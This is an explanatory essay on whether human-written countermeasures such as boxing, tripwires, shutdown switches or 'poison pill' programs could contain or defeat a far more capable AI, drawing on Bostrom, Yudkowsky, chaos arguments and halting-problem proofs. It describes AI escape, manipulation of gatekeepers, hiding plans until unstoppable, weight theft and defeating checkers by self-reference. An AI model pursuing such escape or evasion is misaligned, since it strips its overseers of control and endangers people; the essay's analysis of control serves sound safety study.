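# Can a human-written countermeasure contain or defeat a far more capable AI, and why does fiction often say yes?

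## What is being asked, and four claims that are often confused

AI safety researchers have long asked whether people could stop a machine much cleverer than themselves. Science fiction writers have asked the same question for at least as long, and they often let the human win. In its simplest form, the question is whether a person could write a program, like the "poison pill" in the recent *Mission: Impossible* films, that would stop such a machine when it is loose or about to be.

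Whether a countermeasure can work depends on which AI is meant and what counts as working. People who argue about this are often defending different claims, and some of the confusion comes from the vocabulary.

### The terms

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. This wording comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised the idea. Bostrom also gives a looser definition, an AI that outperforms people "across many very general cognitive domains". In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), a sceptical lecture on the book, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks explains that breadth matters because machines have long beaten people in narrow domains such as arithmetic and chess without being called superintelligent.

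No superintelligence exists yet. In late 2026, the strongest AI systems do better than most people at many software tasks and often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, but they are not far beyond humans at everything. Any conclusion about whether people could contain or defeat a superintelligence is therefore extrapolated from theory or from weaker systems.

A countermeasure is anything people build to stop a hostile or uncontrolled AI. Here it mainly means a program someone writes for that purpose, though an off switch also counts.

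Containment means keeping an AI from affecting the world except through channels that its keepers allow. A computer with no network connection and one supervised screen is a simple case. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter definition, which its mathematics requires. A machine is containable in this sense only if some strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans and lets it act otherwise. A vault that lets nothing out is containment in the everyday sense, but it fails the stricter test because it also blocks harmless actions. A claim that containment is impossible could therefore refer to either sense.

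The capability gap is the difference in ability between the AI and the people and tools opposing it, so a team with good software faces a smaller gap than a lone programmer with a text editor. The gap also has several dimensions. Bostrom distinguishes superiority in speed, in collectivity (many minds working together) and in quality of thought, and Wilks doubts that one brings the others with it. Wilks observes that a person with a superfast mind would still turn the pages of a telephone directory at the ordinary rate. Physical processes would likewise slow an AI that has to act through factories or lorries, though they would slow one that acts through computers much less.

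A more capable system can still have weaknesses. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes draughts-playing machines that learned to beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. They were still clumsy in the endgame because most of them followed the same strategy at every stage, and an opponent who knew this could try to exploit it. A superintelligence would by definition have few such weaknesses, but it might still have some, since the definition covers "practically every field" rather than all of them.

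### From Turing's switch to Good's docile machine

Alan Turing touched on the question in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951. If a machine can think, Turing said, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" He added that people would feel greatly humbled as a species even if they could keep machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments".

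Turing mentioned the switch only as a concession, without arguing that it would work or that it would fail. He dwelt on the injury to human pride, which he compared to being overtaken by the pig or the rat. Earlier in the talk, he said that a person who gives a machine its orders need not know what will follow from them, just as someone who plants a seed need not understand germination. Such an operator may have trouble telling which moments are the strategic ones for using the switch.

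Wiener stated this difficulty explicitly nine years later. To stop a machine in time, people must first find out that it is going wrong, but a machine can act faster than they can learn what it is doing. Then "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." Wiener compared such an operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because the body gets no report of its own position. The argument applies even if the machine is no more intelligent than its operator, as long as it is faster.

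Wiener also retold the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master comes home. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to search his master's books for the counter-spell, he might have drowned before he found it. Anyone who starts writing a countermeasure once the machine is loose is in much the same position.

The best-known early statement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the statistician Irving John Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people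 need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

As Gizmodo has pointed out, people who quote the passage almost always omit that proviso. It is a strange thing to rely on, since the machine itself supplies the means of control, and people are safe because it is willing to explain how to restrain it. This is close to the reverse of the film plot, in which a human thinks of something the machine has missed. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces lines in which Good finds it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction raised the point, and adds that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously.

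### Bostrom's list of control methods

Wilks criticizes Bostrom's book for its roots in fiction and finds it closer to science fiction than to an analysis of how AI works. But later writers most often start from the book's list of defences, which is useful whether or not one accepts its forecasts. Bostrom divides these defences into capability control, which limits what an AI can do whatever its goals, and motivation selection, which tries to give it goals that make it safe whatever its abilities.

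*Superintelligence 13*, a December 2014 reading-group guide to the chapter, lists boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires as the main kinds of capability control.

Boxing limits the AI's contact with the outside world, either physically or by restricting the information that passes in and out. But an AI with no contact is useless, and small leaks are hard to close. Incentive methods set up the AI's environment so that it does better by cooperating. Its keepers might lock rewards behind cryptographic keys, or make it discount later rewards so heavily that no long scheme is worth the immediate risk of detection. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that the AI may not trust humans to deliver the rewards. Wilks adds that someone else can find what one person hides.

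Stunting means running the AI on poor hardware or giving it little information. It is hard to limit the AI enough to make it safe without making it useless, and a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little. Tripwires are tests, hidden from the AI, that shut it down if it crosses some boundary. Its keepers may also set up a honeypot, a tempting opportunity to misbehave, to see whether the AI takes it.

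Motivation selection also comes in four kinds, which the philosopher John Danaher describes in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014). Direct specification means programming in the right motives by hand, as in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. In Danaher's example of how this can go wrong, a robot that must never allow a human to come to harm through inaction puts the whole human race into induced comas. Domesticity means giving the AI modest goals within a small sphere, such as answering questions correctly, though even that goal could drive it to acquire vast resources to be sure of its answers. Indirect normativity means giving the AI a procedure for working out good values and leaving it to carry out that procedure. Augmentation means starting with a mind that already has decent motives, most obviously a human one, and making it more intelligent,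 which risks enlarging its flaws too.

### Before the escape and after it

Bostrom says people have to put all eight of these methods in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, according to a summary of the chapter on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). After that, the AI could hold a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, and constraining it may be impossible.

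The list therefore doesn't include the most common scene in the films, a counterattack against an AI that has already escaped. The closest entry is the tripwire, a program people write to shut an AI down automatically. But people set up a tripwire while they still control the AI, so they can choose where to put it and keep the AI from learning that it exists. People who write a counterattack may not know where the AI is or how many copies of it are running, and they have to send their program somewhere the AI can examine it. Some cases are mixed, such as a back door that designers build into an AI early on and use only after it escapes. These get most of their strength from the early work.

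The distinction also helps in assessing the objection that somebody can always pull the plug. *Superintelligence 13* quotes the science writer Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to manual shutdown, if necessary of the power station that supplies the AI. This is a serious proposal against a machine in one known building, but a much weaker one against a machine that has already copied itself elsewhere.

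### Four claims

With the terms fixed, four claims come apart:

- Some defence is certain to work against a superintelligence.
- People can beat an AI that has already escaped by writing a countermeasure against it.
- A defence that might fail is still worth having.
- People can hold the AI systems that exist today.

Certainty that containment will work requires proof, and is easily lost. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that total containment is impossible in principle. They also accept that approximate methods remain, which in the best case would misjudge whether a machine is harmful at an arbitrarily small rate, though never zero. Their title alone suggests a bleaker conclusion than the argument supports, because a defence with a tiny error rate might be very good.

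A program could defeat an escaped AI without any proof that it would work. Even a hasty one might succeed because of a flaw that nobody had noticed before. This claim is demanding because the AI has already acted and its opponents are catching up. A person could therefore believe both that a well-designed box would probably hold and that, if it did not, no program written afterwards would help.

Whether a fallible defence is worth having depends partly on how often it fails, how bad a failure would be, and what people would do without it. If they would build the AI anyway, a fallible defence looks better than none, but its failures matter more if the defence is what persuades them to build it.

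The claim about today's systems is the easiest to test, because the systems exist, and it is the one people most often extend to the others. *Superintelligence 13* quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who argued that engineers will simply reprogram AIs that behave badly and observed that AIs had not so far made a decision their creators regretted. Kelly wrote this in 2014 at the latest, well before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Even when his observation was fair, holding weak systems was poor evidence that people could hold a superintelligence. Failure to hold today's systems is more informative, because if people cannot do it when they are really trying, their prospects against something far more capable look worse.

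Bostrom accepts one of these claims and rejects another. In Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), he allows that limits on an AI's abilities could be useful in the early stages of building it, so he thinks an imperfect defence can be worth having. He does not think they would keep a superintelligence locked up "forever, or even for a short time", partly because the machine might trick its human gatekeepers into letting it out. These views are consistent because the limits are useful while the AI is still weak enough for them to hold.

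Critics sometimes settle the question by accident when they assume an AI more powerful than the definition of superintelligence requires. In his review of *Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis credited Bostrom with the view that such a machine could achieve "virtual omnipotence". *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that Bostrom never claimed this. Wilks similarly writes in passing that a superintelligence of Bostrom's kind can by definition override any programming that humans give it. If that were part of the definition, every countermeasure would fail and there would be nothing to investigate. Bostrom's actual definitions are about outperforming people at intellectual work. How far that would help a machine against a particular trap needs a separate argument.

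## The argument that a far more capable mind cannot be outwitted

People who think a superintelligence would defeat any countermeasure usually give an informal argument about how little a weaker mind can know of a stronger one's plans. In numbered steps it runs:

1. A countermeasure covers only the strategies its author can foresee.
2. A far more capable opponent has strategies the author cannot foresee.
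3. The opponent can also find the countermeasure, read it and plan around it.
4. So the author has no good reason to expect the countermeasure to work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has been making versions of this argument since at least 2008. Its conclusion is about what the person writing a countermeasure has reason to expect, which is a weaker claim than a prediction of defeat, though Yudkowsky also predicts defeat.

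### Strategies we cannot hold in our minds

An agent is cognitively uncontainable when we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our own minds. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky largely wrote, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. A novice cannot play that well, so a novice cannot predict Deep Blue's moves.

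There is also a strong form, in which the agent knows facts we don't and uses them in strategies we wouldn't recognize as good even if we saw them in advance. Arbital's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but they wouldn't understand a sketch of an air conditioner, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work.

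The strong form makes a countermeasure harder to write. A programmer facing only the ordinary form might list thousands of possible moves and happen to include the winning one. Under the strong form, the programmer could list the winning move and still cross it off as harmless.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes two reasons for expecting the strong kind. The first is that some domains, such as human psychology, are complicated and only partly known, and the ways people have found to exploit them have often been surprising. The second is that history suggests it, since people in the 10th century could not have contained people from the 20th, and we have no special reason to think ours is the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

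But the medieval householder and the engineer who designed the air conditioner had much the same brain. The engineer had centuries more accumulated knowledge, much of it from experiments. History therefore shows that a gap in knowledge can make one side's strategies unintelligible to the other. It leaves open whether a cleverer mind would create such a gap on its own, and how fast.

### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

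Yudkowsky argues in *Belief in Intelligence*, on Read the Sequences, that we can expect a stronger mind to win even if we can't predict what it will do. He imagines Kasparov playing chess against a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and his best guess at the next move would be the same for either. He still expects Kasparov to win.

His everyday example is a local friend driving someone to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any junction, but confidently expects to arrive. To expect this, the passenger must believe that the friend wants to reach the airport, knows the city, and can plan well enough to get there.

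Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* takes its name from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a story about a mind greater than his own. It illustrates the idea with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves you write down how likely you think each legal move is, and RandomBlue picks a move at random according to your probabilities. You then assign the same probabilities to both programs' next moves, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably stronger than you realized and your prospects are worse than you believed, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

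A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay *Expected Creative Surprises* pointed out that an opponent who moves entirely at random is just as hard to predict and very easy to beat. So unpredictability alone is not a sign of strength. Arbital also acknowledges that an AI less competent than we are could surprise us if it searches among options that people find hard to handle. But people who already believe that an escaped AI is more capable than they are should be alarmed when it does something that seems pointless.

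Yampolskiy turns the Deep Blue point into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. The proof covers only precise and consistent prediction, and Yampolskiy accepts that people might predict better than chance.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* also limits the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play and to people predicting without a machine's help. A reader there objected that someone could work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. That would take absurdly long by hand, but a computer with a copy of the program could do it. Developers have copies of their own AI systems, so they can run one to see how it responds to a given situation. This helps them much less once the AI has escaped,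 because it receives information they cannot see and may have altered its own code.

A countermeasure rarely needs exact predictions. Someone can set a working mousetrap without knowing which way the mouse will cross the kitchen. A defence that blocks something every strategy requires will also block strategies nobody has thought of, so the premise that a countermeasure covers only what its author can foresee is false as it stands. The author has to foresee a bottleneck, which is easier. Arbital itself notes that we may be surer of an agent's intermediate steps than of its final goals. Whatever an AI is after, it will probably want computers and electricity. Much depends on whether a far more capable AI would leave any bottleneck for people to block.

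### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much a clever mind could learn from inside a box. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change in brightness, one star each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. People record the changes as a string of bits. The string almost repeats after 16,384 bits, which suggests the rows of a picture. The signal stops after about a month and a half, at 4,194,304 bits, and the world then has ten years to study this single frame.

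The surviving theory is that the picture shows objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. The second frame is consistent with small motions in that space. After the third, the physicists have to make a major correction to their physics. By the fifth, they can predict almost exactly what they will see.

Thousands of years later, the frames show tentacled creatures trying to teach humanity the word "rock". Humans are by then fairly sure that their universe is a simulation on the creatures' computer, and that the creatures are not very bright. The humans pretend to be stupid too. They talk their way onto the aliens' internet, break into its servers, and pay an alien to mix vials that arrive in the post. The vials produce tiny machines, which build better machines. All this takes three alien days, or half a billion human years, from the aliens'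 first attempt at conversation, and the aliens never suspect anything.

The humans in the story stand for the boxed AI, and the aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky was answering people who say that there is a limit to what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. He agrees, but he objects that people assume any bound must be modest, when even the power of a supernova is bounded. One additional bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, but 30 ideally informative bits would be enough to pick out one possibility from a billion.

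Yudkowsky goes further and says that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. A commenter at the newsletter Understanding AI gives this as the prime example of overstating what intelligence alone can do. But Yudkowsky says only that the theory would be one hypothesis under consideration. An AI that needed to rely on the theory would still have to test it, and three frames of an apple would barely distinguish Einstein's account of gravity from Newton's.

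The story's outcome also depends heavily on its set-up. Half a billion years in three days means that the humans live about 60 billion times faster than their keepers. They also have more thinkers of Einstein's ability, so they have all three of Bostrom's kinds of superiority, each to an enormous degree. Their keepers take no precautions, because it never occurs to them that the captives might be cleverer. The story makes it easy to believe that unsuspecting keepers who chat with such a captive would lose. It is weaker evidence that keepers would lose if they expected trouble and allowed very little conversation.

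### Yudkowsky and Soares's case

The fullest recent statement of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. A critical review in Understanding AI, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, divides their case into three claims: people are on course to build such an AI, it will gain great power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to make it use that power well. A countermeasure matters only if the claim about power is wrong or too strong.

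The chapter "We'd Lose" makes this argument and expects much of the AI's power to come from biology. In its view, the hard part is understanding the language of DNA, not making the tools. Its "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to learn to design its own living things. It cites trees, which are self-copying factories that turn air into wood, as proof that such technology is possible.

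The book also includes a fictional account of how AI might kill everyone. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarizes the story: a superintelligent AI releases a very infectious virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to the AI for cures. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that they do not expect this particular story to come true. Huntington (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review of the book for family doctors, notes that they predict only the outcome and not the route to it. This makes their claim hard to test. Showing that the virus plan would fail would not refute the claim, but the plan is not evidence for it either.

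In *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people might not be able to switch off a dangerous AI in time. A smart AI would have reason to hide its plans until nobody could stop it. By the time its operators noticed an escape, it might be running on stolen computers or in a rogue state's data centre. Companies are also slow to switch off a product that earns them money. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when companies caught AIs planning to steal their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the companies found reasons to dismiss each case. They also argue against relying on clever traps, because a superintelligence would know its own weaknesses and ours better than we do.

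This reply is less convincing about an AI that is still contained, because the AI may know about a weak point but be unable to repair it.

### Simple games and rich ones

No intelligence can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, because both sides can learn perfect play, which ends in a draw. Arbital accepts this. Uncontainability therefore depends on the domain as well as the agent. The same is true wherever people know the rules thoroughly. One of Yampolskiy's quoted examples is that an arbitrarily clever agent should still be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals.

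Much containment work tries to leave the AI so few options that its keepers can check them all, as a player can in tic-tac-toe. Arbital's objection is that every game takes place inside the real world. An AI might find a way to make its transistors act as a radio, reach the internet, and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. The example is silly, but the worry is reasonable, because the keepers have to be right about the physics of the machine as well as the rules of the game. Limiting the AI's options doesn't help a program written to chase it across the internet, where it has far too many options to check.

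It is unclear how far ability can rise above the human level. The researcher David Manheim observes in *Davidmanheim's Shortform* that superhuman chess is still chess, and that people can follow most of what the best programs do. He leaves open whether other domains go beyond anything we could understand. Yudkowsky criticizes people who assume that skill tops out near their own level. In his 2025 story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a small-town chess player named Mr. Humman gives himself a 40% chance against a visitor who goes on to beat every player the town puts up.

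### Chaos

A more capable mind can also have little advantage at a task because the task is too hard for anyone. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos makes many predictions impossible even for a mind with unlimited computing power. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts from even the best simulations become useless after about 10 days.

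AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* shows that the uncertainty in a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or roughly 244 million, so an error the size of an atom has become one the size of the disk. A player who measured the ball's position a thousand times more precisely could predict only about four more bounces.

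Chaos rules out one kind of story about a boxed AI, because no mind could calculate the chain of events the story depends on. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) gives the example of an AI that says something to its keeper, which slightly changes the keeper's tone of voice with the next person and starts a chain of events ending in lethal nanotechnology. Chaos may also protect people from manipulation. Where activity in the brain is chaotic, even a perfect copy of someone's brain would stop matching the original within about a second, so an AI could not reliably test what to say on a simulated keeper. AI Impacts concedes that people are often predictable anyway, and that an AI could use rules of thumb about them, as a good salesman does.

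*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that such arguments would also imply that people cannot plan or build things, since the world is just as chaotic for us. For chaos to keep us safe, it would have to govern nearly everything we have not yet learned to predict, and nobody has shown that it does. An agent can also control what it cannot predict. For example, a double pendulum swings chaotically, but rapid vibration will hold it upright.

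That kind of control depends on continuous contact. Chaos does little to hinder an AI that can watch what happens and correct its plan every few seconds, but an AI allowed to send only one short message a day has to forecast much further ahead. So chaos is a real help to keepers who restrict an AI's contact with the outside world, but very little help to people fighting an AI on the open internet, who have to cope with the chaos too.

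Understanding AI makes a related objection that doesn't rely on chaos theory. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow AIs instead of crafting them, and that nobody, however clever, can predict the details of what such a process will produce. Living things came out of an even messier process. If cleverness isn't enough to predict a trained AI, a week of thinking seems unlikely to be enough to master DNA. A superintelligence would probably have to run experiments, which take time and give people a chance to notice. I think this objection is limited, though, because a more capable mind would also design better experiments.

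### Hardware, power and information

Understanding AI also argues that chess is a poor model for the contest. Chess players start with equal forces and can see the whole board, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, and it would not know everything they had prepared. The physicists of the Manhattan Project were smarter than the politicians they worked for, but they needed uranium and an enormous budget to build the bomb, and the politicians stayed in charge.

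Probably the best objection to this argument is that people would have AI help too. Anyone can avoid a humiliating loss to a chess program by running a copy of the same program, which gives about an even chance of winning. The contest would then be between the best AI and humans helped by the second-best, and if the second-best is only a few months behind, the capability gap might be quite small. But this drops the argument's assumption that the opponent is far more capable than the defenders. The defenders' AI would also have to be loyal, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone knows how to ensure that.

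Commenters at Astral Codex Ten argued over whether intelligence leads to power. One said that the cleverest people do not run the world. Another cited Napoleon, Clive and Cortés, who started with modest forces and ended up with empires, and a third replied that nobody remembers the thousands of equally gifted people who had worse luck. These cases settle very little, because none of the three conquerors was more intelligent than his enemies to the degree that a far more capable AI would be more intelligent than humans.

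Because the AI needs hardware and power, it cannot always get around a countermeasure that it can read. Engineers design good ciphers to stay secure even if attackers know everything about them except the key. Similarly, a switch that cuts the electricity unless a guard presses a button every hour works just as well after the AI has seen the wiring diagram. The AI would do better to try to manipulate the guard. A hunter program is more vulnerable than the switch because it runs where the AI could alter or delete it.

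### Would people lose, or only lack confidence?

A programmer who cannot foresee an AI's strategies cannot rule out that one of them will work, but this does not show that one will. To predict that the programmer will lose, Yudkowsky needs the reasoning about Kasparov and the airport. But nobody would expect to reach the airport if the friend had no car, and a large enough handicap in chess changes which player we expect to win. The prediction therefore depends on the AI's starting position as well as its intelligence.

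Proponents reply that the AI has many routes to success and needs only one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Book Review*, calls the final outcome "highly overdetermined" even though the details are hard to predict. If an AI can try ten independent plans, each with a one-in-five chance of working, at least one will succeed about 89% of the time. But the plans may not be independent. If all ten need the same data centre, shutting it down would stop them all.

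Some of the people closest to Yudkowsky's position state it less absolutely than his title does. Mowshowitz would insert "probably" before "dies". Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that a superintelligence would "in principle, probably" have a decisive advantage over everyone else. Even the book's website, in its *Resources for Chapter 6*, calls trying to counter or contain such an AI "a dicey affair". According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves open whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

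The weaker conclusion may be enough to decide whether to build a superintelligence. If defeat means extinction, people should not rely on a countermeasure merely because nobody has proved that it will fail. Yampolskiy thinks unpredictability means AI can never be perfectly safe, but that people can still make it safer because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

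## What mathematical proof rules out, and what it can guarantee

The informal argument depends on guesses about what greater intelligence would let an AI do. A mathematical proof holds however clever anyone is, so both sides of the dispute have looked for one. Alfonseca and colleagues used a theorem about computers to argue that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence, while other researchers hope to use proofs to contain one.

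### The halting problem

Some programs finish, such as one that prints the numbers from 1 to 10, and others run forever, such as one whose only instruction is "repeat this instruction". The halting problem is to write a single program that correctly determines, for any program and its input, whether that program will stop.

Running a program and waiting isn't enough to tell whether it will ever stop. David Evans points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that anyone who gives up after a million steps and concludes that the program never stops will be wrong if it stops after 1,000,001. Checking for a repeated state can identify some programs that run forever, since a program that returns to exactly the same state will keep repeating the same steps. But this check misses programs that run forever without repeating a state, such as one that writes another zero at every step.

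Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give a short proof that no method, however clever, can always tell whether a program will stop. Suppose someone has written a checker that is always right. They could use it to build a second program, Q, which takes the code of any program P and runs the checker to find out whether P would stop when given its own code as input. Q then does the opposite. If the checker's answer is "stops", Q loops forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", Q stops.

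When Q is given its own code, it runs forever if the checker's answer is that Q will stop, and it stops if the answer is that Q will run forever. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can always be right.

Textbooks usually credit this proof to Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but Hamkins and Nenu found that the word "halt" doesn't appear there. Turing designed his machines to run forever, and he proved that no general method can answer some related questions, such as whether a program will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene published the halting argument in 1952, and Martin Davis gave the problem its name in 1958.

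The halting problem is undecidable, which means no single program can answer it correctly for every input. Many individual cases are still easy, such as a program that counts to 10.

### Rice's theorem and Cohen's virus

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that the limit on predicting halting also applies to any other behaviour that some programs have and others don't. No program can always tell which are which. For example, nobody can write a tool that determines, for every possible password checker, whether it accepts exactly one password. The theorem is about what programs do, so a tool can still check whether a program's text contains the word "delete". Alfonseca and colleagues add that displaying superintelligence is also a kind of behaviour, so people may not be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived.

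Fred Cohen, a pioneer of research on computer viruses, applied the same trick to them. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), he imagines a perfect virus detector and then writes a program that runs the detector on itself. If the detector labels the program a virus, the program infects nothing, so it isn't a virus. If the detector labels it harmless, the program infects other programs.

Cohen also considered a virus that inserts pointless statements into its own code as it spreads. No program can always tell whether two such versions are equivalent. An escaped AI could likewise alter its copies, and no program written to hunt them down could be guaranteed to recognize them all.

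But for any particular virus, there is a program that can detect it. If a virus always has 1234567 on its first line, a program that looks for that line will catch it. The virus's author can then change the line to 123456, and the defender has to start again. Cohen expected this to continue indefinitely, with neither side winning.

The same limits apply to the AI. However intelligent it is, it has no method for correctly deciding, for every program, whether that program is a trap. Cohen suggested using this kind of limit to defend against a malicious compiler. A compiler turns source code into a program a computer can run, and this one recognizes the login program and adds a back door to it. People could write a new login program so different from the old one that even the "best AI program of the day" could not recognize it in the time available. This is about as close as the theory comes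 to supporting stories in which the hero defeats an AI with a poison pill. But the AI can refuse to run any program it doesn't understand.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues begin with a program R, which runs the superintelligent machine, and its input D, the state of the world. They then define two functions:

- Harm(R, D) returns "true" if running R on D would harm humans, and "false" otherwise.
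- Control(R, D) uses Harm to decide what to do. It blocks R if the answer is "true" and lets it run if the answer is "false".

The proof that nobody can write Harm uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes any program T and any input I, runs T on I, and then runs an instruction called HarmHumans(). T runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone by itself. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops, but not if T runs forever, because then it never reaches HarmHumans().

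If Harm returns "true" for HaltHarm, T must stop on input I, and if it returns "false", T must run forever. Harm would thus solve the halting problem for every possible T and I, which is impossible. So neither Harm nor a version of Control that is always right can exist.

This proof is valid, but it applies to programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that, because the machine and the world are arbitrarily complex, the machine must be able to run any program on any input, and that at least one of the operations available to it harms humans. They conclude that judging such a machine is as hard as judging all programs.

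*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives an example in which the dangerous act is opening a safe. A program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture says there is no such number. People have checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody had proved it when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. The program passes every test anyone can run, yet nobody can certify that it is safe. A guard watching the program would learn that it was unsafe if it ever opened the safe, but couldn't confirm that it is safe even after watching for a thousand years.

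The theorem doesn't rule out a guard that acts while the program is running. Control has to decide whether a program is harmful before the program runs, but a guard could let HaltHarm run and block HarmHumans() if the program reaches it. Evans makes this point about antivirus tools that monitor what programs do. In theory they could be perfect, and the hard part is defining malicious behaviour without also blocking useful behaviour. Harm in the proof is a single labelled instruction, but a real AI might do harm through a hundred ordinary emails, and a guard would have to identify which one to stop.

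### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

Some press coverage of the paper suggested that safe AI was mathematically impossible. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) says that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about particular ones. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, we can predict exactly what a program will do if it just prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes.

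CSER also rejects the added assumption. People could design an AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs, and it is hard to see why a superintelligence would run them. A person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing which ones to work through.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated some of this. They accept that formal verification, a mathematical proof that a particular program has a stated property, works for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. But they think a program restricted enough to verify would be too limited to be worth having, because a machine that could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the whole state of the world as its input.

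I think CSER is right about the theorem. The argument depends mostly on the assumption that solving a hard problem requires a program capable of anything, which is false. But CSER's reply is less comforting than it sounds, because it is about carefully written programs. Developers train today's AIs and can't read the result as they would ordinary code. CSER also concedes that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice.

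It can be very hard to prove whether even a tiny program will ever stop. Alfonseca and colleagues mention about 40 Turing machines with only five internal states that seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. Each machine's complete instructions would fit on a postcard, but it took mathematicians decades to resolve the last of these cases, in 2024.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no test can judge every AI, and propose building AIs only from operations that people have already proved safe. They would also require the AI to stop within a finite time. A time limit makes the question decidable, since a checker can run the program until the limit and see what happens. Pérez-Acle proves that no always-correct checker can do much better than running the program in this way on every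 program.

Real computers also have finite memory, so each must eventually stop or repeat a state. This makes the halting problem solvable for them in principle. But a computer with just 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² possible states, a number more than 39,000 digits long.

### How often a fallible checker would fail

Whether the tiny error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate checkers is good news depends on who chooses the programs.

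Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. A checker that watched only the first eight steps wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe programs in the longest group. One that watched 128 steps missed none. Pérez-Acle then built eight checkers and wrote a program to defeat each one. Each program ran the checker on the program's own code, then did the opposite of what the verdict implied. Seven of the eight checkers were wrong every time. The eighth was always right, but only because it ran each program for the entire time limit.

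Checking a superintelligence that can read the checker and write its own programs is much more like the second test than the first, so its keepers would learn very little from an error rate measured on ordinary programs.

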